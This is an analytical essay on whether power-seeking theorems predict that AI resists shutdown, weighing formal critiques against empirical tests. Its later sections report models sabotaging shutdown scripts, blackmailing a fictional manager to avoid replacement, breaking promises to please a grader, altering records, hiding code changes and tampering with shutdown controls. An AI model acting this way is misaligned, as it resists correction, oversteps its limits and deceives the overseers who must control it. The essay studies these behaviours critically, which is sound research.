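"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" uses the video game Montezuma's Revenge as its main illustration of learned behaviour. Each item a player holds at the end has a fixed value, and the learner can navigate the first room and three others. Suppose training produces a player that stays in the first room and takes the key. If all the values are positive and different, the key must be worth more than the sword in a room further on, because otherwise the player would have gone for the sword. If the two values are swapped, training produces a player that leaves the first room to get the sword. An ideal player would collect both items, so the argument matters only for learners that fall short of the ideal. Swapping the values doesn't have this effect on DQN, which never leaves the first room.

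Equal values are left out because, as Turner and Tadepalli note, a learner's bias would then keep it in the first room. Bias can also affect choices between unequal values. For example, in the earlier Pac-Man game, with three endings worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a learner might choose the nearby ghost unless a fruit is worth at least 6 more. Each row below covers two of the six possible orders.

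| Reward for death | Best reward for a fruit | Unbiased learner | Biased learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | death | death |
| 5 | 10 | fruit | death |
| 0 | 10 | fruit | fruit |

The unbiased learner survives in four arrangements out of six, and the biased one in two. There are still two fruits and one ghost, but with the biased learner four settings lead to death and only two to a fruit. No rearrangement can send all four to different settings that lead to a fruit, so the condition fails, and the tendency reverses. A learner biased towards fruit would instead show a stronger tendency than the theorem guarantees, so we can't tell from the number of outcomes alone which way a real training method will lean.

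Another problem is the requirement that rearranged settings stay under consideration. If a company rewards a model for code that passes tests, rearranging those rewards among all possible outcomes yields graders that reward broken code or blank pages, which no company would use. If we consider only graders that somebody might use, the orbit may shrink until it contains no rearrangement that leads to power-seeking. Whether any remain depends on which graders companies use, and we can't determine that by counting outcomes.

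The promise experiment is in effect a small test of retargetability, though its researchers didn't present it as one. The setting that changes is what the model believes the grader rewards. The early snapshot of o3 usually keeps its promise under either belief, so changing that belief doesn't retarget it. The late snapshot usually breaks the promise under one belief and keeps it under the other. This fits Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that more capable training makes systems easier to redirect. Retargetability doesn't produce a tendency to break promises here, because the theorem requires more settings that lead to power than settings that don't, and the experiment has only one belief on each side.

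The theorem's condition remains untested for current systems. To apply the theorem to a language model, we would need to know that rearranging the training reward, within the range developers might use, reliably turns runs that end in harmless models into runs that end in power-seeking ones. On this point, Turner and Tadepalli only speculated that advanced agents may form internal goals and that different rewards would instil different ones, much as rewiring a person's sense of reward would change that person's priorities.

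### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training leaves the agent with a goal, chosen at random from the goals compatible with its training. Following an early version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, they define a goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes the agent favours or disfavours. They then simplify this to a reward function of the agent's own, which can differ from the one used in training, so Turner's objection doesn't apply directly.

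An example shows how the shutdown result works. In a new situation, an agent can shut down, which is worth 10 under its goal, or go to a workshop, which is worth 0.5 at every step from then on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the workshop is worth 5 in total, so the agent prefers to shut down. If the two values are swapped, the workshop is worth 100 and shutdown only 0.5, so the agent prefers to stay on. Both goals fit the training equally well if the agent never encountered either outcome there. Each additional place the agent can keep returning to allows another such swap, so with n such places, at least n/(n+1) of the goals favour staying on. The proof requires the agent to give enough weight to future rewards. If the workshop were ten steps away and γ were 0.5, all future visits together would be worth about 0.004 of a single immediate visit, and the proof would not apply.

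In this argument, the agent no longer has to be optimal for the training reward, but the proof still assumes that it chooses optimally for its own goal in a situation it has never seen. An agent with poor judgment might shut down by mistake, even if staying on would serve its goal better. The paper's list for future work omits the assumption of optimal choice.

The swap can also produce a goal that is incompatible with training, although Krakovna and Kramar treat it as obvious that rearranging the values of unseen outcomes preserves compatibility. Suppose the agent could have reached the workshop during training but didn't. If the swap makes the workshop worth 100, staying away was not optimal, so the new goal doesn't fit the training. The argument works if the agent could not have reached the swapped outcomes from its training environment, or if "compatible" means optimal only among the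 options the agent actually tried.

The theorem also requires that shutdown be new to the agent, so, read literally, it does not apply when a developer makes shutdown part of training. This literal reading is odd for a language model. If a state is the whole text so far, almost every conversation is new and can never lead back to a training text, so the required separation from training is easy to satisfy. But a network responds to a new text largely according to how it learned to respond to similar ones, and the theorem ignores that similarity by letting the values of new states vary freely.

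The assumption of a random draw does the same, and I trust it least. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training, and the agent went for the end. In o3, helping the user and pleasing the grader fit equally well wherever the grader rewarded what users wanted, yet the measured preference shifted towards pleasing the grader as training went on. Neither case involves shutdown, but both suggest that training produces some of the goals that fit it much more readily than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues more generally that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment lend only limited support to instrumental convergence, which is supposed to hold for a wide range of both.

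A biased draw could also push the share of agents that avoid shutdown above n/(n+1), for example if training on long projects favours goals that take a long time to achieve. Nobody has established how likely training is to give current systems a compatible goal that resists shutdown rather than one that accepts it. To find out, researchers would have to train many models that behave alike in training, give each a kind of off switch it had never encountered, and count how many used it.

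## Does "optimal for most goals" mean that an AI would probably disempower people?

Until somebody runs that experiment, we can use the theorems to count goals, but not to estimate how often training produces them. Even if 99 of every 100 goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, concluding that a trained agent has a 99% chance of avoiding it requires a step from "most" to "probably". Concluding that the agent would disempower people requires another step, from avoiding shutdown to permanently taking control away from them. Critics have attacked both steps.

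### What counting predicts about neural networks

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tested the step from "most" to "probably" on a question whose answer we already know. They were responding to an argument in Carlsmith's later report about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims afterwards. According to the argument, a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than non-schemers, and other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

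Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to whether neural networks generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything on other inputs, so there are more possible memorisers. By this reasoning, we should expect training to produce a memoriser. Before deep learning, many researchers did expect networks with more parameters than training examples to fail in this way.

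The example in the essay is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on 992 of the problems. A rule that gets those 992 right may give any answer to each of the other 99,999,008, so the number of rules that fit the training perfectly is

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 10^430,096,561

A rule picked at random from these would get about 5,000 of the unseen problems right, or one in 20,000. So few rules get more than half right that standard high-precision software rounds their share to zero. Yet networks trained on such problems learn to add numbers they have never seen.

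Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that real networks can represent the bad rules. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on unseen examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the unseen examples, and their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like these. Wider networks can represent even more bad rules, yet they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

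In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner quoted a draft of this argument at length. He concluded that counting how many functions have a property doesn't show that training will probably produce one of them. He therefore listed his own two power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments. The 2021 theorem weights all members of an orbit equally, just as the addition count does with rules, and neither shows which one training would produce.

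The addition example is an even closer parallel to Krakovna and Kramar's paper, which Turner didn't list. They swap the values of states that the agent never encountered in training and get another goal that fits the training. Similarly, changing the network's answers to addition problems that were not in its training data gives another rule that fits the training. Krakovna and Kramar then assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the goals that fit. The same assumption about addition gives a wildly false prediction. Their proof and the addition count are both valid, but neither works as a forecast.

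Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. The rule works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. Elsewhere its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives any event a 50% chance.

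The addition example refutes an inference, but Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less. When an argument for scheming fails, we have to rely on our other evidence, which need not support a number that low. One reader of Turner's essay agreed that larger networks with light additional training probably won't scheme, but still thought 5% was a better estimate.

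Scheming may also be harder to detect than memorising. A few more addition problems would expose a memoriser, but more tests might never expose a schemer because, as a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued, good behaviour in tests serves almost any long-term goal. The same commenter thought the CoinRun agent was far from capable of this kind of scheming, and wasn't sure that it was a good way to think about the best language models either.

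Belrose and Pope reply that the scheming argument relies on a mind whose goal is separate from the engine that pursues it, so that the same engine could pursue any goal. They argue that such an engine is inefficient because it has to be ready for goals the system will never have. They expect training to produce many habits, each triggered by certain situations, and they regard "goal" as our name for a pattern in those habits. If they are right, the power-seeking theorems have a similar problem, because the theorems hold an agent's competence fixed while changing its goals. The separation is more plausible if future systems are general planners that can take on any task described in plain words.

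### Counting parameters or programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has long argued that training could produce deceptive systems, agreed that counting functions is invalid. According to a note Turner added to his essay on 5 March 2024, Hubinger said his own arguments had instead always concerned either a network's parameter settings or a weighting of computer programs by their length.

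The difference is considerable, because many parameter settings can produce the same function. Among programs of exactly 20 bits, a rule that takes 5 bits to state leaves the other 15 free, so 32,768 programs carry it out, while only one carries out a rule that needs all 20 bits. If we draw programs at random, simple rules come up far more often, although there are fewer of them. Writing out the full table of answers to the 100 million addition problems would take about 179 megabytes, while a program that adds takes a tiny fraction of that. If we count programs, we should therefore expect the network to learn to add, so the memorisation parallel is no objection to this kind of counting.

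Turner notes some evidence that the volume of parameter settings that produce a function predicts fairly well how often training finds that function. So Hubinger may well have chosen the right quantity, but nobody has measured it for scheming or power-seeking. Hubinger agreed that we don't understand the space of parameters well enough to make such arguments effectively. Turner thinks anyone who could measure it could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalise. He dismisses the weighting by program length as irrelevant to neural networks. A short program can still take a very long time to run, and deception takes a lot of computation because the deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story.

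In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, a reader asked what counting goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that any count needs weights, and that under every reasonable weighting most of the goals an AI might learn differ from what people want. That may be true, but it is a judgement about weights that nobody has worked out. The first reader pointed to CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin, even though astronomically many other rules also fitted those episodes.

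*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, includes the missing condition in its definition of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". People design training to produce Ys, and how strong a reason that gives us to expect them is an empirical question.

### Swapped values and Dreamland

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the orbit itself. An agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little from what it would do if those values were shuffled among the outcomes, unless it could easily have ended up with the shuffled values.

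He imagines a choice between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who prefers robbery, so half the orbit (the set of all ways to assign these values to the options) favours crime. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), three-quarters of the orbit would favour a crime, and with 99 possible crimes, 99% would. The extra options don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

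Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent system could likewise learn enough about morality to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This understates the problem, because he treats the alternatives to shutdown as grievous harms, while in the theorems most of them are just other things the agent could be doing. A system that would never rob anyone might still resist shutdown because it thought its work was doing good. It would have to learn to accept being switched off even then, and it may not learn that from a general aversion to harm.

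His most original objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. An agent can shut down or go to one of three other states, and can stay for ever wherever it ends up. If it maximises average reward and the four rewards differ, shutdown is best for a quarter of the reward functions in the orbit. The thought experiment then replaces the off state with Dreamland, a set of nine linked rooms. The agent does a different harmless thing in each room, such as counting a particular flock of sheep, and it can move between the rooms but never leave Dreamland. Nine of the twelve final states are now in Dreamland, so going there is best for three-quarters of the orbit. The same reasoning from the theorem that seemed to predict resistance to shutdown now predicts that most agents will enter Dreamland.

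Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two replies. They can accept the result, in which case developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling their AI about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see the nine rooms as hardly different from being off. He has some sympathy for the second reply, and it is surely the right one for real agents. But it implies that states are not interchangeable with respect to an agent's goals, and the argument that an AI would avoid shutdown assumed that they were.

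A defender could add that an AI with work to do in the world will care about more differences outside Dreamland than inside it. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what AI systems want, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need no such assumption. Belrose and Pope's complaint about indifference also applies here. Splitting one harmless state into nine triples the share of goals that favour it, even though nothing anyone cares about has changed.

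### From a useful means to a catastrophe

Even a reliable forecast that an AI would avoid shutdown would not be a forecast that it would disempower people. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- A means is useful: having it would raise the chance of achieving many different goals.
- Agents are likely to pursue it.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

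Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people seek control of the whole world, and he doubts that expecting to fail is the only reason, because most people find the prospect unappealing.

The 2021 theorem supports a stronger claim than one might expect. It concerns which action is optimal after accounting for everything in the agent's reward function, which can include a dislike of robbing banks. So it supports the claim that, in suitable environments, most goals would lead ideal agents to seek access to a larger set of possible futures. But it doesn't show that they would go to catastrophic lengths to get it.

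Turner and colleagues had only a conjecture about disempowerment: that the best policies for very farsighted agents tend to gain power by gathering resources, which leaves any other agents worse off. They did not prove this or argue for it at length.

Thorstad considers two arguments for the conjecture and objects to both. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open needs all the resources it can get, both to use them and to stop people from using them against it. Thorstad replies that disempowering people may close options too, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to deal with, and that an agent can want to keep its options open without putting that above everything else. The second is that the conjecture follows from the result about POWER. Thorstad replies that an agent that wants to save the whales would seek POWER too.

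He also argues that the theorem becomes relevant only later in the case for AI risk, once we already believe that an AI is trying to disempower humanity. If somebody then suggested switching it off, the theorem would explain why that could fail. This undersells the result, which also covers agents with harmless goals. He is right, though, that it doesn't show an AI would try to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to stay on might make itself useful, plead with its operators, attack them or copy itself to another server. The model in the 2021 paper contains no operators, so it can't show which of these actions most goals would favour.

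### What random desires would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow sets aside all objections about training and asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would probably choose if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Even on this assumption, he finds little support for the idea that catastrophe is the default.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to seek. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Gallow argues that we can't assume such drawbacks would be tiny for a superintelligence like Sia without already knowing something about her desires, because a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon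 as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational.

He proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, however the choice is set up. With three or more acts, she is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble to Sia is an average over its possible results, so it is seldom extreme. If an act could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, its value varies only half as much across her possible desires as that of an act with one certain outcome. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several. In one of his illustrations, the chances that Sia prefers each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias has no simple connection with survival or power. For example, a new and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying.

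Gallow does find some of what Bostrom predicted. Sia tends to protect her present desires, and in decisions with several stages she leans towards acts that give her more choices later. The second tendency resembles the candy game result. Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense, but concedes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth".

Gallow's results are less reassuring than his conclusion suggests. He proves that in a choice among n acts, Sia has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one. If a superintelligence with random desires had three acts available, and one was to seize control of the world, it would have at least a 25% chance of doing so. That doesn't make catastrophe the default, but nobody would knowingly switch on such a machine. If anything should reassure us, it is that the desires of trained systems are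 not random, a point Gallow sets aside for the sake of argument.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he asks whether power is a convergent goal for agents that maximise expected utility but whose preferences we know almost nothing about. He drops the theorems' assumption that the agent adds up discounted rewards. Instead, he represents a position by the set of lotteries it offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. A position gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

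The strength of the resulting tendency depends on what "wider" means. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some extra ones, an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first improves on the second in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will even take a small risk to get it. If the first position's larger set of options contains only a relabelled copy of the second's, as in the 2021 theorem, an agent with random preferences is at least as likely to choose the first as the second, but may be no more likely.

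This partly supports the traditional list of useful means. A dead agent gets one lottery over outcomes, and a living agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival usually adds options without removing any. Free information does the same, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney admits that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

Often there is no fact about which of two positions offers more power, or at least none that would help us predict what an unknown agent will do. Tarsney proves this with two options, shown here for four possible outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the highest expected utility that two different agents can get from each option.

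| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dreads one outcome (utility 0), content with the rest (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Longs for one outcome (1), cares nothing for the rest (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't say which option an agent will probably choose unless we know which kind it is, and no definition of power will change that.

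The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But an attempt could fail. If we score absolute power at 1 and a failed attempt at 0, the agent will try only if its chance of success is greater than the score of its prospects without an attempt. An agent that already expects to get 90% of what it wants needs better than a 90% chance, while a 10% chance is enough for one that expects only 5%. Tarsney says that calculations of this kind would be the most interesting next step, and that they need a well-motivated assumption about which preferences an AI is likely to have.

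Tarsney leaves much of the case for AI risk undefended. He doesn't argue that AI systems will have goals resembling random ones or that alignment is hard, and he isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Power in his sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. In his example, friends ordering pizza are so obliging that each would get any topping they asked for, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. That seems likely enough between people and a misaligned AI, but Tarsney leaves the formal study of that competition to others.

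### A defence of the theorems

A defender of the theorems can accept almost all of this and still argue that they are useful. If an agent has 99 lasting alternatives to shutdown, weighting goals equally gives odds of 99 to 1 that it will avoid shutdown. Training would have to favour goals that accept shutdown by 99 to 1 just to make the odds even. The addition example shows that training can overcome far longer odds, but there the 992 examples and the network's bias towards simple rules both favoured addition. The original CoinRun training provided no such guidance, and the agent learned the wrong goal. So the count of alternatives matters most when training doesn't address shutdown and we don't know which goals the network is biased towards. In that case, it gives us reason not to assume that the agent will let itself be switched off merely because nobody taught it to resist.

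The case for AI risk doesn't require that an AI would probably disempower people, either. Tarsney remarks that even odds of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The theorems do support the modest claim that an AI could resist shutdown without malice or a survival instinct, but that claim covers only the desire to stay on. The idea that staying on would mean overpowering people comes from the informal argument, which is based on the fact that people are the ones who might switch the AI off.

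### Which objections also reach the informal argument

In that informal argument, Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith start with an agent that already has a goal and plans well, and observe that resources and freedom from interference would help it. The Dreamland example doesn't undermine this argument, because an AI trying to build something in the real world has no reason to count sheep in Dreamland, however many rooms there are to count them in. The point about swapped values doesn't apply either, because the argument is about one agent with one goal and doesn't involve swapping values.

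However, people often rely on counting again to explain why the agent would have a bad goal in the first place. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI would aim at something other than what it was trained for "because there are many ways to perform well in training". The memorisation parallel is as strong an objection to that claim as it is to the theorems. It doesn't apply to people who expect bad goals for a specific reason, such as that the people who grade an AI's answers make mistakes it can learn to exploit.

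Gallow's and Thorstad's objections weaken the informal argument most. That argument usually starts from the claim that power is useful, and they are right that this doesn't settle whether an agent will give up what it must to get power, let alone how far it will go. Carlsmith partly anticipates these objections by treating high-impact power-seeking and full disempowerment as separate premises. Tarsney's pairs of options that nobody can rank are a problem for anyone who predicts behaviour from power alone, with or without a theorem.

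Thorstad also objects to the informal argument directly. He argues that misalignment alone does not imply catastrophe, since a system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument requires systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs everything. He doubts that training will produce such systems, because language models understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

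This is good evidence that such models won't misread instructions as stupidly as the machines in older thought experiments. It is weaker evidence about what a capable system would do when it had something to gain, because a model gives up nothing by answering an ethical question correctly. In the experiment with o3, the late snapshot almost certainly understood its promise to the supervisor but usually broke it when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

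Two further objections apply to the informal argument but not to the proofs. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and asks whether the existing accounts can support his alarming conclusion. The theorems avoid this question by stating exactly when one action is better than another for a given reward function. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not protect its goals from change, which contradicts Bostrom and is in tension with Gallow's finding that Sia would tend to protect hers. An agent's reward function never changes in the power-seeking theorems' models, so the theorems don't address this dispute and can't support the common claim that an AI would resist having its goals rewritten.

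## What has the behaviour of real AI systems added?

In tests since 2025, AI systems have sabotaged their own shutdown and blackmailed fictional managers, and in July 2026 some broke into a real company's computers. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes language-model agents as the first widely accessible systems powerful enough for researchers to test instrumental convergence in detail, and treats the results as support for it. Whether they support it depends on why the systems acted as they did, because a system can resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

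### What would count as distinctive evidence

In both the theorems and the informal argument, an agent avoids shutdown because staying on serves its goal. This explanation makes predictions that other explanations don't. If we give an agent many unrelated goals, such as proving theorems, booking travel and weeding a garden, it should keep its options open for most of them. It should also stop resisting shutdown when staying on no longer helps, and turn itself off when that would serve the goal better.

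The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a version of this, as Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button, apart from any consequences of doing so.

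| Why the system resists shutdown | Task unfinished | Staying on no longer helps | Being off would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on serves its goal | resists, for most goals | has no reason to resist | shuts itself down |
| It has learned to value survival | resists | resists | resists |
| It is unsure which instruction comes first | may resist until someone clarifies | complies | complies |
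| It is acting out a familiar story | depends on the story | depends on the story | depends on the story |

Most experiments test only one or two cells of this table. Even if a system matched the first row in every cell, that would show only that it chooses useful means to its goal. It wouldn't show which goals training tends to produce, because the researchers usually choose the goal and write it into the prompt.

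### Shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published the best-known shutdown test in 2025 and later extended it to thirteen models. A model works through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it is told that running the command again will trigger a script that shuts it down. It counts as resisting if it still answers later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

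Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why this happens. When they warned Gemini 2.5 Pro that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its reasoning was about finishing the maths or at least saving its answers. The team then stated that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained which command to run. Gemini now complied every time, as did o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. All three still complied when the team told them they would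 be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The team concluded that the models had resisted because the instructions were unclear.

This is strong evidence against an overriding urge to survive, since the threat of replacement should have triggered one. It is much weaker evidence against the theorems' mechanism. In another version, the shutdown message arrived only after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models complied every time. The first and third rows of the table both predict resistance while the task is unfinished and compliance afterwards, and the experiment can't distinguish between them because it used only one kind of task. One of Palisade's researchers has since agreed that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the resistance, and that a general wish to survive does not.

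People disagree more about how much this matters. Some think a model that blocks its shutdown to finish some maths is already reasoning as Omohundro predicted, and that an instruction that fixes this case won't cover all the other unwelcome actions that could help with a task. Others think a model that stops when told to has no fixed aim of its own, and that developers who can state goals and limits in plain words are well placed to prevent the worst outcomes. Grok 4's 67% is a problem for the second view, because that instruction was already fairly plain.

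Thorstad argues that Palisade's results give us little reason to expect resistance when a catastrophe is at stake. He says that the models would have done no significant harm by finishing the quiz, that the study used a single task, and that the problem lies largely with one model, Grok 4. His first point is the most important. The last is easy to overstate, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 unless told not to.

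Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, replaced the quiz with 150 recorded pieces of software and computer work. The team, which includes Thornley, inserted a shutdown request at ten points in each recording, in six wordings, and tested how seven recent models responded, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, accounted for most of the failures.

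One of the six wordings removes the model's reason to keep working by stating that the team has cancelled the task and won't use its changes. It produced the fewest failures in all three settings. In the developer sessions, the failure rate was 0.3%, against 2.7% for a plain order to stop. We would expect this from systems that carry on in order to finish a job. But the rate was also only 0.4% for an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, which doesn't make the job any less worthwhile, so the apparent authority behind a request seems to matter too.

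Some of the models' explanations also suggest that they were trying to finish the task. Kimi received a warning that its budget was nearly used up, ending with an order to stop, and wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. But in almost a fifth of all failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop and then chose the response for postponing shutdown, so not every failure was defiance.

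Failures were often far more common without the signature check. On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23%. But a system that ignores an order to stop may be rejecting a false one. When Biyani and colleagues hid a false shutdown request in data the models were reading, Fable 5 stopped in one of 32 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26.

### Blackmail and borrowed instincts

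In its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails. In the best-known version, Claude Opus 4 could learn from them that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

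In one version, the researchers tried to remove the motive for blackmail by assigning the model no goal and stating in the emails that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still turned to blackmail. A system that resists replacement only because staying on serves its goal should not have resisted here. Some models doubted that the replacement shared their priorities, which would restore the motive, but others simply declared self-preservation critical. The blackmail test therefore fits the theorems' mechanism less well than the maths quiz does, although its results are more alarming.

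Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came largely from the models' initial training on text, and that later safety training, mostly on ordinary chat, failed to correct it. The company had also considered badly chosen rewards as a possible cause. In one experiment, training on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about the test scenario. The training left blackmail just as useful for avoiding shutdown, but it may have changed what the model values or what sort of character it plays.

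Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but says its audits can't yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other misconduct in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records or hid a change to code.

Other experiments also suggest that models pick up survival behaviour from human writing. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), models in a simulated world sought out energy, and some put reproduction first, though nobody had given them survival as a goal. The researchers attribute this to the abundant reasoning about survival in human writing, which the models absorbed. Researchers at the University of California found that models would act to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) gives imitation of people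 and "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" as possible explanations. The theorems explain why an agent would protect its own options, so they don't predict that it would protect other models.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's advice on replacing an AI system changes with the role it is given. The model sees the same performance figures in two roles, first as the system in use, which faces replacement, and then as the candidate to replace it. A model that based its advice only on performance would give the same answer in both roles. If it instead recommends keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second, this suggests an attachment to itself, or to the role that the prompt gave it. The bias was strongest when the two systems performed almost equally well.

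*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* emphasises that Anthropic found similar behaviour in models from several companies, and mentions a December 2025 test that used a robot. The similarity across companies makes it unlikely that the behaviour is a quirk of one company's training. But the theorems concern variety in goals, not manufacturers, and models from different companies learn from much the same human writing.

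### The closest test so far

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closest to testing the mechanism directly. Ten models were given seven computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. The shortcuts included taking credits from another team's budget, overriding maintenance controls, and tampering with the controls that would shut the machine down. Each job had eight versions, and every model did each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked what the model had done, so the main results don't depend on the model's own account of its reasons.

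The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows seven of the eight versions, with 210 runs each.

| Version | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut useful but forbidden | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut useful, rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut useful and permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
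| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, models took it 17 times if it helped with the job but only once if it didn't, so usefulness clearly mattered. This is the best evidence so far for the second prediction, that the behaviour disappears when it no longer serves the goal. But the model had permission in both versions, and choosing a permitted action because it is useful shows only competence. The study has no version in which the shortcut was both forbidden and useless, so it can't show how far usefulness explains the rule-breaking.

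The evidence for the first prediction, that the behaviour appears across many goals, is weaker. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, and two Gemini models accounted for 57. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The seven jobs may not be seven different goals, because a model that has learned to finish whatever a user asks could be pursuing that same goal in all of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that such behaviour does not by itself confirm the thesis of instrumental convergence, and they included some shortcuts only for comparison.

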